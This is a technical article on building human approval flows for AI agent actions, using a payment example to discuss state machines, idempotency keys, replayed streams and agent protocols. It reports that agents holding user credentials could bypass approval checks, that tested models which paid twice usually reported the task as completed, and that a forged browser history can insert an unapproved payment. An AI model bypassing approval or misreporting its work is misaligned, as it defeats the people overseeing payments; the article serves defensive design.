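The page might show "Approved" while the server is refusing the request because it expired a second ago. The bookkeeper closes the laptop and Ada doesn't get her money. If the page later removes the word "Approved" without explanation, the bookkeeper may pay her by hand, even though the first attempt might have gone through.

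Removing the card too early has a similar effect. In CopilotKit 1.56.5, `resolve` clears the pending request from the page before sending the answer, and the hook has no code to bring the card back if sending fails. A Cancel button can also mislead. If the agent signals an interrupt with a custom event, one of the two methods CopilotKit supports, CopilotKit says that `cancel()` only dismisses the card, and the agent never receives an answer. The bookkeeper thinks the payment has been refused, but the request may still be open on the server.

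The repair is to show immediately that the page is sending the answer, and to take the result from the server:

```jsx
async function onApprove(request) {
  setStatus(request.id, "sending");
  try {
    const reply = await sendApproval(request.id, request.digest);
    setStatus(request.id, reply.status);  // approved, expired, replaced...
  } catch {
    setStatus(request.id, "unknown");     // the answer may have arrived
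    await reloadFromServer(request.id);
  }
}
```

The screen needs the "unknown" status because the server may or may not have received the click before the connection dropped. "Approved" and "paid" should also be separate statuses, since the bank can still refuse the transfer after the user approves it.

With TanStack, the server likewise validates a whole batch of drafts before it accepts any of them, and the sample code disables the buttons in the meantime. If an answer is invalid, the card keeps the last valid draft and displays the error. The sample offers a Retry button only after a transport failure, because resending a stale or expired batch can't succeed. If the server stores answers one by one, a failed attempt may have saved some of them, so TanStack tells developers to reload the pending records first and retry only the answers that weren't saved.

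### Two tabs, or a phone and a laptop

If the bookkeeper opens Ada's request on both a phone and a laptop, each device has its own copy of the browser state. The bookkeeper might reject the payment on the phone and an hour later find the laptop still showing an Approve button. The server needs a rule for handling a second answer. The simplest rule is that the first answer it accepts closes the request. The laptop should then display something like "You rejected this on your phone at 14:02", which is more useful than a general error. If both devices send the same answer, the server can return the existing result without acting again.

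The page can make this situation less common by listening for updates from the server and disabling the buttons when the request closes. It can't rely on receiving every message, because phones suspend pages in the background and laptops go to sleep. A page should therefore reload the request's status when it comes back into view:

```js
document.addEventListener("visibilitychange", () => {
  if (!document.hidden) reloadOpenRequests();
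});
```

The page should keep its Approve buttons disabled until the reload finishes, or a quick click could still use the old copy. Tabs in the same browser can also notify each other directly, but those messages don't reach the phone.

A batch of requests can stall when someone answers them on different devices. Suppose payments to Ada and Ben are waiting in TanStack's client, and the bookkeeper approves Ada's on the laptop and Ben's on the phone. Neither device has a complete set of answers, so neither sends anything and the run keeps waiting. CopilotKit's hook also collects answers in the page until the set is complete. A card with an unsent answer should show "not sent yet" instead of "approved".

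A page can also lose a request that other devices still show. In CopilotKit's *useInterrupt*, starting a new run clears the pending interrupts from the page. If the bookkeeper types another question on the laptop, Ada's card may disappear there but remain on the phone. The server determines whether the payment can still go ahead, and the laptop should not treat the missing card as a refusal.

### Old requests in a replayed stream

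Chat pages usually receive the agent's work as a stream of events. After a lost connection, the server may send earlier events again so the page can catch up. If the page creates a card whenever it reads "request 17 opened", the replay can make it show a request that the bookkeeper answered yesterday.

The turn has two runs. The events of the first end with Ada's request still waiting for a decision, and the answer is part of the second. A page that replays only the first run therefore shows the request as pending after it has been answered, even though the replay of that run is accurate.

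TanStack solves this by linking the runs. The second run carries a `parentRunId`, the ID of the run that paused, and the client follows these links during a replay. If the second run ends without another interrupt, the client removes the first run's pending decisions, even if the link arrives late. Intermediate events about tool calls don't count as an answer. In TanStack's *Apply Answers*, the server reports an error if a resume arrives without the link.

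Systems without such links can number each change to a request, so that the page can ignore events older than what it already has:

```js
function onEvent(event) {
  const known = requests[event.requestId];
  if (known && event.version <= known.version) return;
  requests[event.requestId] = event;
}
```

This code works after a brief interruption but not after a reload, because the page then starts with an empty list and "request 17 opened" looks new. The page should first load the current requests from the server and then apply only later events. With TanStack, the application can also check whether a set of requests came from a saved copy or from the current session. To be safe, the page could show restored requests without active buttons until the server confirms that they are still open.

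A replay must not repeat actions. Some tools run in the browser, for example to fill in a form. When TanStack restores a call to one of these tools, it leaves the call pending and doesn't run the code again. Likewise, when a page replays an old stream that contains "the bookkeeper approved request 17", it should update the card without sending another approval.

### What the browser may decide alone

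The browser can hold the only record of how one person is using a page, such as which card has focus, which details are expanded, how the list is sorted and how far the person has scrolled. It can also hold drafts, such as a half-typed reason or an edited amount, as long as each draft belongs to a particular version of a request. Losing any of this may slow the bookkeeper down, but no other program needs it to decide whether to pay Ada. But once the bookkeeper submits an edit, the server has to check it and keep its own copy.

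The browser must get from the server any information that someone else can change or that determines what the agent may do. That covers which requests are open, their exact arguments, who may approve them, when they expire, and whether the server has accepted an answer or made the payment. The browser may keep copies so that the page loads quickly, but only the server can confirm that they are correct. CopilotKit's hook doesn't resume an expired interrupt, which avoids a pointless message, but the server must still check the deadline itself.

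This division is harder to keep when the browser holds the master copy, because the page has no server record to reload. Even if the history is signed, the signature doesn't show whether the user has already answered the request in another tab with the same copy. For payments, the server needs to store at least which requests are open and which approvals it has used.

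## A state machine for approval requests

Clicks, deadlines and replacements can reach the server in any order. A *state machine* is a model that lists the states a thing can be in and the events that move it between them. Developers can use one to set a rule for every event that affects an approval request, including a click that arrives a second after the request expired.

### Why true/false flags fail

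A developer might first describe a request with four flags: `visible` (the card is open for a decision), `submitting` (the page is sending the answer), `approved` and `executed`. Four flags allow 16 combinations, but only five make sense: no flags set; `visible`; `visible` and `submitting`; `approved`; and `approved` and `executed`. The other eleven include a payment that ran without approval and a card that is still open after the bookkeeper has decided. These combinations arise by accident, when one piece of code changes its flag and another fails before changing its own.

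The five useful combinations also can't distinguish all the states a request can be in. All four flags are false whether the bookkeeper rejected the request, the request expired, or the agent replaced it. If `executed` is false, the payment may not have started, may be in progress, or may have failed.

MUI's *Tool Approval* includes a sample confirmation card with a single flag. The page sets the flag to true when the agent needs an answer, and a click on either button sets it back to false. This works for one question at a time. If a second question arrives while the card is open, setting the flag to true again changes nothing, so the user answers only once, and the flag doesn't record which question the answer was for.

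TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture* describes a fault caused by two flags in its browser client. `isLoading` is true while a stream from the server is open, and `continuationPending` is true while the client is continuing after an earlier approval. Suppose the bookkeeper approves Ada's payment. The resulting stream brings a request for Ben's, which the bookkeeper approves before the stream ends. Because `isLoading` is true, the client postpones its check for new approvals. When the stream ends, the postponed check runs but stops because `continuationPending` is still true. The client then clears that flag but doesn't run the check again, so Ben's approval never reaches the server.

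TanStack keeps a single state for each tool call, but the fault came from separate flags that control the connection. The repair adds a third flag, which records that the client skipped a check and still has to run it.

### One state, with its own data

The alternative is to give each request exactly one state, and to store with it only the data that makes sense in that state. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, this could look as follows:

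```ts
type ApprovalRequest = { id: string; call: ToolCall; digest: string } & (
  | { state: "pending";    answerBy: Date }
  | { state: "approved";   decision: Decision; startBy: Date }
  | { state: "rejected";   decision: Decision }
  | { state: "expired";    expiredAt: Date }
  | { state: "superseded"; replacedBy: string }
  | { state: "executing";  decision: Decision; startBy: Date; key: string }
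  | { state: "succeeded";  decision: Decision; receipt: string }
  | { state: "failed";     decision: Decision; reason: string }
  | { state: "unknown";    decision: Decision; startBy: Date; key: string }
);
```

A receipt exists only if the payment succeeded, so code that displays the receipt of a pending request doesn't compile. By contrast, MUI's type for a tool call has a single state field, but the output, error text and approval are optional in every state, so the compiler would accept a denied call with an output.

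The compiler checks only the program's own code. Data from a database or a browser can still have the wrong shape, so the server has to check it when it arrives. The server also needs a log of past states, because the current state of an expired request doesn't show whether someone had approved it first.

### The transition table

In this table, "failed" means that the payment did not happen and can no longer happen. "Unknown" is short for "outcome unknown".

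| From | Event | Guard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | The agent proposes a call | The arguments are complete and the rules require approval | **Pending.** The server stores the call, its digest and a deadline |
| Pending | A person approves | The ID and digest match, and the person is entitled to approve | **Approved.** The server stores who decided and when, and sets a deadline for starting |
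| Pending | A person rejects | The ID matches and the person is entitled to decide | **Rejected.** The server tells the agent |
| Pending or approved | The deadline passes | The server's clock confirms it | **Expired.** The page disables the buttons |
| Pending or approved | The agent replaces the call | The server saves the new request in the same step | **Superseded.** The old request points to the new one |
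| Approved | The server is ready to pay | The digest matches and the preconditions hold | **Executing.** The server uses up the approval, saves a key, then contacts the bank |
| Approved | The server is ready to pay | The digest or a precondition does not match | **Failed.** The server does not contact the bank |
| Executing or unknown | The bank confirms the payment | The confirmation belongs to this request | **Succeeded.** The server stores the receipt |
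| Executing or unknown | The bank rules the payment out | Nothing is still in progress | **Failed.** The server stores the reason |
| Executing | No clear answer arrives | The time for a reply has run out, the error is ambiguous, or the server has restarted | **Unknown.** The invoice stays blocked |
| Unknown | The server tries again | The key is the same, the bank still holds it, and the start deadline has not passed | **Unknown**, until the bank answers |

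Excluding the first row, the table has nine kinds of event and nine states, which make 81 possible pairs, and it covers 13 of them. For the other 68, the server leaves the state unchanged and returns it to the sender. A second click on Approve therefore returns "already approved" or "expired" and has no other effect.

The table has no row for a bookkeeper who withdraws an approval before the payment starts. A firm that wants to allow this could add a tenth state, "withdrawn", which would also cover runs that the user stops.

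The server should make each change with the compare-and-set operation described earlier. Before it handles any other event, it should check whether the deadline has passed. Otherwise, a timer that runs a few seconds late would leave the request open past its deadline.

The guard for a rejection doesn't need the digest. If the arguments have changed since the page displayed the card, a rejection stops a payment the person hasn't seen, and the agent can ask again, whereas an approval could release the wrong payment.

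It is harder to decide whether a change to the approval rules between approval and payment should affect that payment. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that fixes the version of the rules when the transaction begins and uses that version for the final check. This makes it easier to establish later why a payment went through. AI SDK evaluates its current rules again before it runs the tool, and a denial at that point stops the call even if a person approved it and the signature is valid. If the firm bans payments to Ada's bank at noon, AI SDK's method would stop a payment that the bookkeeper approved at 11:55. That method seems safer for payments, and the server can still record which version of the rules applied at each step.

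### Submitting, a state that only the browser has

Between the click and the server's reply, the page shows the request as "submitting". The server can't store this state because it can't detect a click that hasn't reached it yet. Meanwhile, the bookkeeper's phone may still correctly show the same request as pending.

A click moves the card from pending to submitting, and the reply moves it to whichever state the server reports. If no reply arrives, the browser code in the previous section shows "unknown" and reloads the request. This "unknown" means that the answer may or may not have reached the server, while the server's own "unknown" state means that the bank may or may not have paid.

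If sending the answer fails, MUI's built-in card instead makes the buttons available again and leaves the request open so that the user can retry. But the server may have received the first answer even though the page got an error. If the bookkeeper clicks Approve, gets the error and then clicks Deny, the payment may already have started. The server has to respond to the second click with "approved" or "executing", and the page has to display that state.

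### Four invariants

An *invariant* is a statement that stays true whatever happens. The transition table should guarantee four of them.

First, each request gets at most one decision. Only a pending request accepts one, so if two people click at the same moment, the database accepts only one change. Standing permission doesn't need an exception, because in the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, reusing an earlier decision creates a new record for the current action that points to the original decision. The new record can't be the basis for another reuse, so an auditor never has to follow a long chain to find the person or rule that authorized a payment.

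The second is that no payment runs without a matching approval, because the only row that leads to "executing" starts from "approved". But an agent that can read the bank password can pay without going through the server, so the guarantee holds only if the bank requires a credential that the agent can't get. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require that only the component that makes the final check holds the credential. They point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent could bypass the check.

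The third is that a request never leaves a final state. Rejected, expired, superseded, succeeded and failed are final, but unknown is not. To try again after a failure, the agent has to create a new request and get a new approval. If the bank reverses Ada's payment next week, the reversal gets its own record. If the bank confirms a payment that the server has recorded as failed, the server should alert someone, because it closed the request too early and a second payment may be on its way.

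The fourth is that each approval has at most one effect. The server can make sure it uses each approval only once, but it may have to resend the transfer if the bank's reply doesn't arrive. Only the bank can then prevent a double payment.

### Approval, expiry and replacement in six orders

Request 17 is for a payment of 200 euros to Ada. The bookkeeper must answer it and the payment must start by 11:00. Around that time, the bookkeeper approves the request, the deadline passes, and the agent replaces the request with request 18, for 240 euros. These three events can arrive in six orders, and the result depends on the order and on whether an approved payment waits in a queue or starts at once.

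| Order of events | Request 17 if payments wait in a queue | Request 17 if payments start at once |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, expire, replace | Expired | Executing, then the bank's answer |
| Approve, replace, expire | Superseded | Executing, then the bank's answer |
| Expire, approve, replace | Expired | Expired |
| Expire, replace, approve | Expired | Expired |
| Replace, approve, expire | Superseded | Superseded |
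| Replace, expire, approve | Superseded | Superseded |

A request in the queue closes when it expires or is replaced, whichever happens first. The approval never releases the 200 euros, and request 18 waits for its own decision. If request 17 has already expired, the server still opens request 18 but leaves 17 marked "expired" instead of changing it to "superseded".

If payments start at once, an approval that arrives first takes effect, and the other two events come too late. The server must then refuse to open request 18, because the bookkeeper could approve it while the bank is still paying the 200 euros. It reports to the agent that request 17 is in progress. Once the 200 euros have gone out, the agent can propose a payment for the missing 40.

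If "approved", "expired" and "superseded" are separate flags, all three end up true whichever of the six possible orders the events happen in. A server that then checks only `approved` makes the payment every time. A server that checks all three refuses, but the flags don't show whether the bookkeeper clicked in time, so the page can't explain the refusal.

A server that remembers nothing between events has a related weakness. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes runtime checks for high-risk agents and tests them on 18 hand-written sequences of updates, reviews and proposed actions. The full model, which ties each approval to the version the reviewer saw, produced the expected result in all 18. A check of the same fields without any memory did so in 12, and a version that kept approvals valid after the context or the rules changed did so in 13. Since the paper supplies both the sequences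 and the correct answers, these counts show that the designs behave differently, but not how often the difference would matter in use.

### The bank pays, but the reply gets lost

At 10:00:00 the server moves request 17 to "executing" and sends the transfer. The bank pays Ada, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. At 10:00:30 the server stops waiting. It can't tell whether the transfer never reached the bank, is still in progress, or has gone through.

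If the page now shows "failed", the bookkeeper will probably pay Ada by hand. If the model gets the same message, it may propose the payment again, and the bookkeeper may approve it. The new request has its own ID and valid approval, so it passes every check on the server and Ada gets 400 euros. The page should show a message such as "The bank has not confirmed this payment. Please do not pay Ada another way yet", and the model needs the same information.

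An *idempotency key* lets the server try again safely. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) defines the key as a unique value that the client generates so that the receiving service can recognise retries of the same request. It is an Internet-Draft, not a standard, but it lists payment companies such as Stripe, Adyen and PayPal among those that already use the idea.

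The firm's server, as the client, creates a key for request 17, saves it and sends it with the transfer. The bank stores the result under that key. When the server repeats the transfer with the same key, the bank finds the finished payment and returns the stored receipt without paying again. Request 17 moves from "unknown" to "succeeded", and Ada has 200 euros. If the first transfer were still in progress, the draft would have the bank return error 409, and the server would wait. If the server sent a different amount with the same key, the bank would return error 422.

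The server has to save both the key and the "executing" state before it contacts the bank. Otherwise a restart could erase the key, and a server that crashed after paying but before recording "executing" would find the request still marked as approved and pay again. If the server records "executing" first and crashes before sending anything, it finds a request with no reply after the restart and treats it as unknown. That may cause a delay but not a second payment.

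### Which key to use

Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the approval record, so every retry under the same approval has the same key and any new approval gets a different one.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead computes the key from the agent, the action, its data and a time bucket, such as the current hour. This works if the server saves the key and reuses it for retries. If the server recomputed the key for each attempt, a transfer at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 could have different keys, and Ada might get 400 euros instead of 200. Two separate payments of 200 euros to Ada could also have the same key if their data matched and the agent made both in the same hour. The bank would then ignore the second payment. Including the invoice number in the data would prevent this.

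Server code should look up the saved key instead of letting the model choose one, because the model's choice can depend on how the prompt describes the keys. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a timed-out action, a valid key for repeating it and, in some versions, an extra invalid key. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two related models, Sol and Terra, used the valid key every time. The test had only four tasks, and the researchers picked the wordings, so it can't show how often this would happen in practice.

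### Why checking first is not enough

Without a key, the server could check the bank's records and resend the transfer only if the first one is missing. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this can't work in general.

Suppose the server's method always gets Ada paid within ten minutes if the first transfer never ran, which means it has to send a second transfer within that time. Now suppose the first transfer reached the bank but is stuck there for eleven minutes. Until it runs, the bank's records look as if it had never arrived, so the server sends the second transfer and Ada is paid twice. The same happens whenever the first transfer takes longer than the method's time limit plus the delay before the transfer shows up in the bank's records.

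Liu and colleagues replay each decision against the possible hidden outcomes. For Ada's payment, their scoring gives these totals in euros:

| Next step | First transfer never ran | Still in progress | Done, but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the same key | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Send again with a new key | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Wait | 0 | 200 | 200 |

A retry without a valid key can therefore look successful in a test where the first transfer never ran. Liu and colleagues count such a retry as unjustified unless there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. The transition table's guard for "failed" requires the same proof.

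Li also measured the problem using nine models and simulated services for payments, email and similar tasks. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56%. Offering keys on every action lowered the overall rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. Models repeated 432 late-arriving actions with the original key, and none took effect twice. The remaining duplicates occurred when a model sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry. In 90% of cases with a duplicate, the model reported the task as completed, so a firm can't rely on the agent to report a double payment.

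Waiting before checking works if the bank guarantees a short maximum delay. In Li's test with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of cases and took an average of 50 simulated minutes per task. When the software attached keys automatically, the result was right in 94% of cases and took a minute and a half. These results come from a simulation, but the delays that make checking unreliable can occur in any service that queues requests.

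### What a key cannot settle

A key prevents a second payment, but it doesn't always show what happened to the first. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that version 1 of the payment company's API stores the first response under the key and returns it on a retry, even if it is error 500, a general server error. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, an operation that returned this error may still have had an effect, so retrying with the same key won't show whether Ada has her money.

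Stripe advises treating the outcome as indeterminate and checking the payment's own record, the Stripe dashboard, or the notifications Stripe sends about completed operations. The client should not resend the request with a new key until the outcome is clear. If the payment's data includes the firm's own request number, the server can match a later notification to request 17.

In version 1, Stripe may also delete keys after 24 hours, and reusing a deleted key can then start a new payment. Stripe advises clients to stop retrying after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one, and to contact support if the records don't show what happened. In version 2, Stripe keeps keys for 30 days and tries to complete failed work when the client retries.

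An approval also limits how late the server can retry a transfer. If the first transfer never reached the bank, a retry three hours later would pay Ada long after the approval had expired, perhaps after the owner had paid her by hand. The table therefore allows retries only before the start deadline. After that, the server should only look for evidence and keep the invoice blocked until it finds some.

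### States that MUI's lifecycle lacks

MUI's documentation lists seven states for a tool call. The table sets them beside the states of the model above.

| This model | MUI's lifecycle |
|---|---|
| Before the request exists | `input-streaming`, `input-available` |
| Pending | `approval-requested` |
| Submitting (browser only) | `approval-requested`, with the buttons disabled |
| Approved | `approval-responded` |
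| Rejected | `approval-responded`, then `output-denied` |
| Executing | `approval-responded` |
| Succeeded | `output-available` |
| Failed | `output-error` |
| Expired | none |
| Superseded | none |
| Outcome unknown | none |

MUI has no states for expired, superseded or outcome unknown, and no separate states for approved and executing. The name `approval-responded` covers a "yes", a "no" and a payment in progress, so the page needs other data to tell them apart. *Tool Approval*, from the web application database company Convex, uses the same name and explains that after an approval it means the tool is running.

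MUI's list describes what a chat page should draw. The developer's own server runs the tool and can keep all nine states, but MUI's list has no exact match for three of them. The closest match for an expired request is `output-denied`, which MUI describes as "User denied the tool call", although nobody did. The closest match for an unknown outcome is `output-error`, and a page that displays it as "failed" may lead to the double payment described above. A developer can avoid this by sending the server's own state along with MUI's and drawing a custom card for the three missing states.

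### Testing the orders automatically

If the transition table is a function that takes a request and an event and returns the updated request, a few lines can test all six orders:

```ts
for (const order of permutations(["approve", "expire", "replace"])) {
  let request = newRequest();
  for (const event of order) request = next(request, event);
  const closing = order.find((event) => event !== "approve");
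  expect(request.state).toBe(closing === "expire" ? "expired" : "superseded");
}
```

Four events can occur in 24 orders and ten in more than 3.6 million, so longer tests have to pick sequences at random. Writing down the correct final state for each sequence is then impractical, but the test can check the four invariants after every event. For example, it can check that the fake bank has never paid twice under one approval.

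fast-check's *Advanced*, part of the documentation for a JavaScript testing library, describes two methods that suit this. In model-based testing, the developer defines the possible operations and the library searches for a sequence that breaks a rule. For *race conditions*, faults in which the result depends on which of two events happens first, the library has a scheduler that changes the order in which waiting operations finish. This matters because a server can begin handling a click, wait for the database, and handle an expiry in the meantime. Dubien (2025), in *What's new in fast-check 4.1.0?*, says that the scheduler should try as many orders as possible. Once it finds a fault, the developer can keep that case as a permanent test, since fast-check's *Race conditions* also describes a scheduler with a fixed order.

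The scheduler controls only the operations that the test hands to it, so the test replaces the real database and bank with simple imitations. The imitation bank should sometimes pay and then lose the reply, because many developers would otherwise never test that case. The compare-and-set step needs a separate test with several connections to a real database, since the imitation database might handle conflicts correctly even if the real query doesn't.

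A developer can also check the design before writing any code. *Anumati* (2026) describes consent between agents as a state machine with seven states, written in TLA+, a language for specifying such systems. A checking program went through every state reachable within set limits, including a maximum of three policy versions, and found no violation of nine properties. The check covered only the specification, so the code that implements it may still contain mistakes.

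*Anumati* has seven states, including "Stale", which blocks the agent until it gets new consent. The model for payments has no such state because the server often receives no event when an approval goes stale and can find out only by checking the preconditions.

### Costs in code and delay

The transition function is short, and most of the work is in the code around it. The server needs a log, a timer for deadlines and a job that looks for evidence about unknown outcomes. The page needs wording for each state, and someone at the firm has to deal with payments whose outcome is still unknown after a day. If the developer later adds a state, pages that users opened before the change will have no code for it, so they should disable their buttons and show a message to reload.

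The server writes to the database when it accepts the approval, when it starts the payment and when it gets the result. These writes usually take milliseconds, so they add little to the time spent calling the bank and reading the request. Published measurements are lacking. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a design with similar steps but have not yet compared its performance in deployment. The longer delays are deliberate. A bookkeeper may have to approve a payment again because the first approval expired, or wait a day before paying Ada by hand because the bank hasn't confirmed the transfer.

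Some tools need fewer states. If a program on one computer asks before each command, does nothing else while it waits, and runs the command immediately once approved, it may never need "expired" or "superseded". It still needs "unknown" if the command contacts another service, because the connection can fail after the command has taken effect.

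## What published protocols and libraries require

Developers can take part of this design from a protocol or library. Each one specifies some behavior, such as what a request contains or what happens to a late answer, and leaves the rest to the application. Its documentation is evidence of how its makers intend the software to behave, but it doesn't show whether the code or the applications built on it follow the rules.

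Before the draft of version 1.0, AG-UI defined only the structure of its messages, and the rules for using them existed only in the code of its own client. The adapter that connects AG-UI to LangGraph, LangChain's library for multi-step agents, still has the standard interrupt message switched off by default. According to AG-UI's *Interrupts*, this is because some older clients stop resuming once they receive it.

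### The fields and rules of an AG-UI interrupt

A paused AG-UI run ends with a list of interrupts. The entry for Ada's payment could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "int-17",
  "reason": "tool_call",
  "toolCallId": "call-17",
  "message": "Send 200 euros to Ada?",
  "responseSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "approved": { "type": "boolean" } },
    "required": ["approved"]
  },
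  "expiresAt": "2026-10-07T11:00:00Z"
}
```

Every interrupt needs an `id` and a `reason`. If the reason is `tool_call`, the agent must also supply a `toolCallId`, which identifies the call sent earlier in the run. The arguments are in that call, not in the interrupt, so a page that displays only the `message` relies on the agent to have included the right amount of detail in it. The `responseSchema` sets the form of the answer, in this case an object with a boolean called `approved`. The `metadata` field can hold anything else.

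To answer, the client starts a new run on the same thread (the same conversation) and sends the interrupt's ID, a status and a payload:

```json
{ "interruptId": "int-17", "status": "resolved", "payload": { "approved": true } }
```

The ID must come from the interrupted run. A single resume must address every open interrupt. Until that resume arrives, the agent must answer any other input on the thread with an error. Sending the same answer twice must be safe. A client must not answer after the time in `expiresAt`, and a late answer produces an error. The agent may check the payload against the schema, and it should report a missing or invalid payload instead of failing silently. The agent must send any state needed for the resume before it announces the pause, so that a server can rebuild the run without keeping the paused program in memory.

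OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets an application resume an agent while some approval requests are still unanswered. If the bookkeeper has approved Ada's payment but is still looking for Ben's invoice, the application can run the agent again, and the agent pays Ada and then pauses again for Ben. This gives Ada's approval less time to go stale. AG-UI's rule is safer if two actions make sense only together, such as cancelling an order and placing its replacement.

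### Expired and unknown requests in the 1.0 draft

AG-UI's current rules, read literally, can leave a conversation stuck. Suppose requests for Ada and Ben are both open, and Ben's expires at 11:00. At 11:05 the client is not allowed to answer Ben's request, but it must address both requests together before it can send anything else. An implementation could avoid this by no longer counting an expired request as open, but this isn't in the rules.

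Under AG-UI's *Interrupts and Resume*, part of the draft for version 1.0, nobody can answer an expired interrupt. The client has to abandon it before the conversation can continue. At 11:05 the client would therefore send the approval for Ada together with an entry that abandons Ben's request. Leaving Ben's request out would not count as abandoning it. AG-UI has not ratified the draft and warns that the wording isn't final.

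The draft also handles unknown IDs more leniently. Under the current rules, an answer to an interrupt that the agent can't identify produces an error. Under the draft, the client still breaks a rule by sending such an answer, but the agent should skip it, issue a warning and continue the run. Skipping it does not release a payment, because the draft separately requires an entry for every interrupt of the paused run. If the page sends "yes, 16" when only 17 is waiting, the resume fails before the run starts because request 17 has no answer. If it sends both "yes, 17" and "yes, 16", the agent pays under 17 and ignores the other answer. The bookkeeper may then believe that both payments went out, so the page has to display the warning.

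The draft doesn't specify a format for `expiresAt` and lets the program that receives the interrupt decide whether the deadline has passed. AG-UI's own client parses the value as a date and compares it with the current time. Relying on the client's check alone is unsafe for payments because a laptop's clock can be wrong, so the server still has to check the deadline itself.

### Matching an answer to its question

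AG-UI matches answers to requests by ID. OpenAI's toolkit in effect does the same, because the application passes the pending item itself to `approve` or `reject`. LangChain's LangGraph uses two methods. Its agents consist of *nodes*, functions that each do one step, and a node pauses when it calls `interrupt()`. If several nodes pause in parallel, the application can send a list that gives the answer for each interrupt's ID. But if one node calls `interrupt()` more than once, LangGraph matches the answers strictly by order.

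This order is easy to disturb because LangGraph does not continue from the line where the node paused. It runs the whole function again from the top, and each `interrupt()` that already has an answer returns it immediately. Consider this made-up node:

```ts
async function payInvoices() {
  if (await isUnpaid("Ada")) {
    const ada = interrupt("Pay Ada 200 euros?");
    if (ada) await pay("Ada", 200);
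  }
  const ben = interrupt("Pay Ben 50 euros?");   // fault: position can change
  if (ben) await pay("Ben", 50);
}
```

The bookkeeper approves Ada's payment. LangGraph runs the function again, the first `interrupt()` returns "yes", the server pays Ada, and the function pauses to ask about Ben's payment. The bookkeeper refuses, and LangGraph runs the function once more. Ada's invoice is now paid, so the function skips her question, and Ben's becomes the first `interrupt()`. LangGraph returns the first stored answer, the "yes" for Ada, and the server pays Ben 50 euros even though the bookkeeper refused.

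Removing the check on Ada's invoice would restore the order, but the line that pays Ada would run again when Ben's answer arrived, and she would have 400 euros. LangChain warns against both mistakes, telling developers not to skip interrupts conditionally, to make any action before an interrupt idempotent, and to put actions into separate nodes where possible. With one node per payment, neither fault can occur in this example.

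CopilotKit's default target, described earlier, also depends on order, but in that case the browser picks the wrong request. Here the mix-up happens on the server, even if the browser sends the right ID.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* uses a broader identifier. Its `approveWorkflow` function takes the ID of a *workflow*, a task that the platform can pause and continue later. This ID is enough to identify the approval when an expense claim needs only one. If a claim needs approval from a manager and then from the finance department, both approvals share the workflow's ID, so the application needs another way to distinguish a repeated click by the manager from the finance department's answer. Cloudflare's sample also takes the approver's name from the caller as an argument. A real application should take the name from the login instead, so that one user can't approve as another.

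### Yes, no and a closed window

In AG-UI, the status `resolved` means only that the person responded. A refusal is also `resolved`, with `approved: false` in the payload, while `cancelled` means that the person gave no meaningful answer. A server that pays whenever the status is `resolved` would therefore pay even after the bookkeeper clicked Reject.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents with servers that supply tools, distinguishes these answers more clearly. A server may need to ask the user a question during a tool call, which the protocol calls *elicitation*. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three responses. "Accept" means that the user submitted the form, and "decline" means that they explicitly refused. "Cancel" covers everything without a clear choice, such as when the user presses Escape or clicks outside the window, or when the browser fails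 to load. A server can treat a refusal as final but ask again later after a cancellation.

A form can reintroduce the confusion. If the bookkeeper submits a form with the box "Pay Ada 200 euros" unticked, the response is "accept" with the value false, so the server has to check both. The form may also include default values, which clients should fill in if they support them. If the server sets the default to true, the box appears already ticked, and a bookkeeper who presses Submit just to close the window approves the payment. For approvals, the default should be false, or the server should leave out the box and treat "accept" alone as approval.

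The protocol leaves the window's appearance open, but clients must make clear which server sent the request, offer clear ways to decline and cancel, and let people review and change their answers before sending them. Servers must tie each request to the client and the user. They must not collect payment credentials through a form, because the form's contents pass through the client, and must send the user to a web page instead. For a web page, "accept" means that the user agreed to open it, and the client receives no direct report of what happened there.

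LangChain gives similar advice for firms that approve payments in a separate system. The resume then shows only that the bookkeeper has come back, so the agent should look up the decision in the approval system and pause again if there is none yet. If someone wants to change the payment, the agent should create a new job in that system instead of using the resume to change the old one.

### Checks on the call and its arguments

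An identifier links an answer to a request but doesn't show that the request still has the same arguments. Before TanStack's browser client offers Approve and Reject for a particular tool, it checks that the tool, the call ID, the interrupted run and its generation match the client's own records. It also checks hashes of the *schemas*, which describe what data a tool or an answer may contain. If anything differs, the client treats the request as a general question, without the tool-specific controls. The server checks the hashes again when it validates the batch.

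The schema hashes detect a change in the software. Suppose the bookkeeper leaves a request open overnight, and by morning the developer has added a required cost centre to the answer form. The new schema has a different hash, so the server can refuse the answer instead of trying to fit it to the new form. But the hashes can't distinguish 200 euros to Ada from 2,000 euros to Adam, because both consist of a positive number and a name and so follow the same schema.

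Without server storage, TanStack takes the values from the browser's message history. AI SDK, a toolkit by the web hosting company Vercel, does the same in its usual chat setup. Because the server has no original to compare against, anyone who controls the browser can insert a proposal the model never made, such as a payment of 5,000 euros to a stranger, and add an approval to it.

AI SDK checks the rebuilt call's input against the tool's schema and applies the developer's current approval rules again. A payment of "minus 200" or a payment by someone who has lost the right to make payments would fail. The 5,000 euro payment would pass, because the amount is a valid number and the rules require only an approval, which the forged history contains. Vercel added both checks in a pre-release of version 7.

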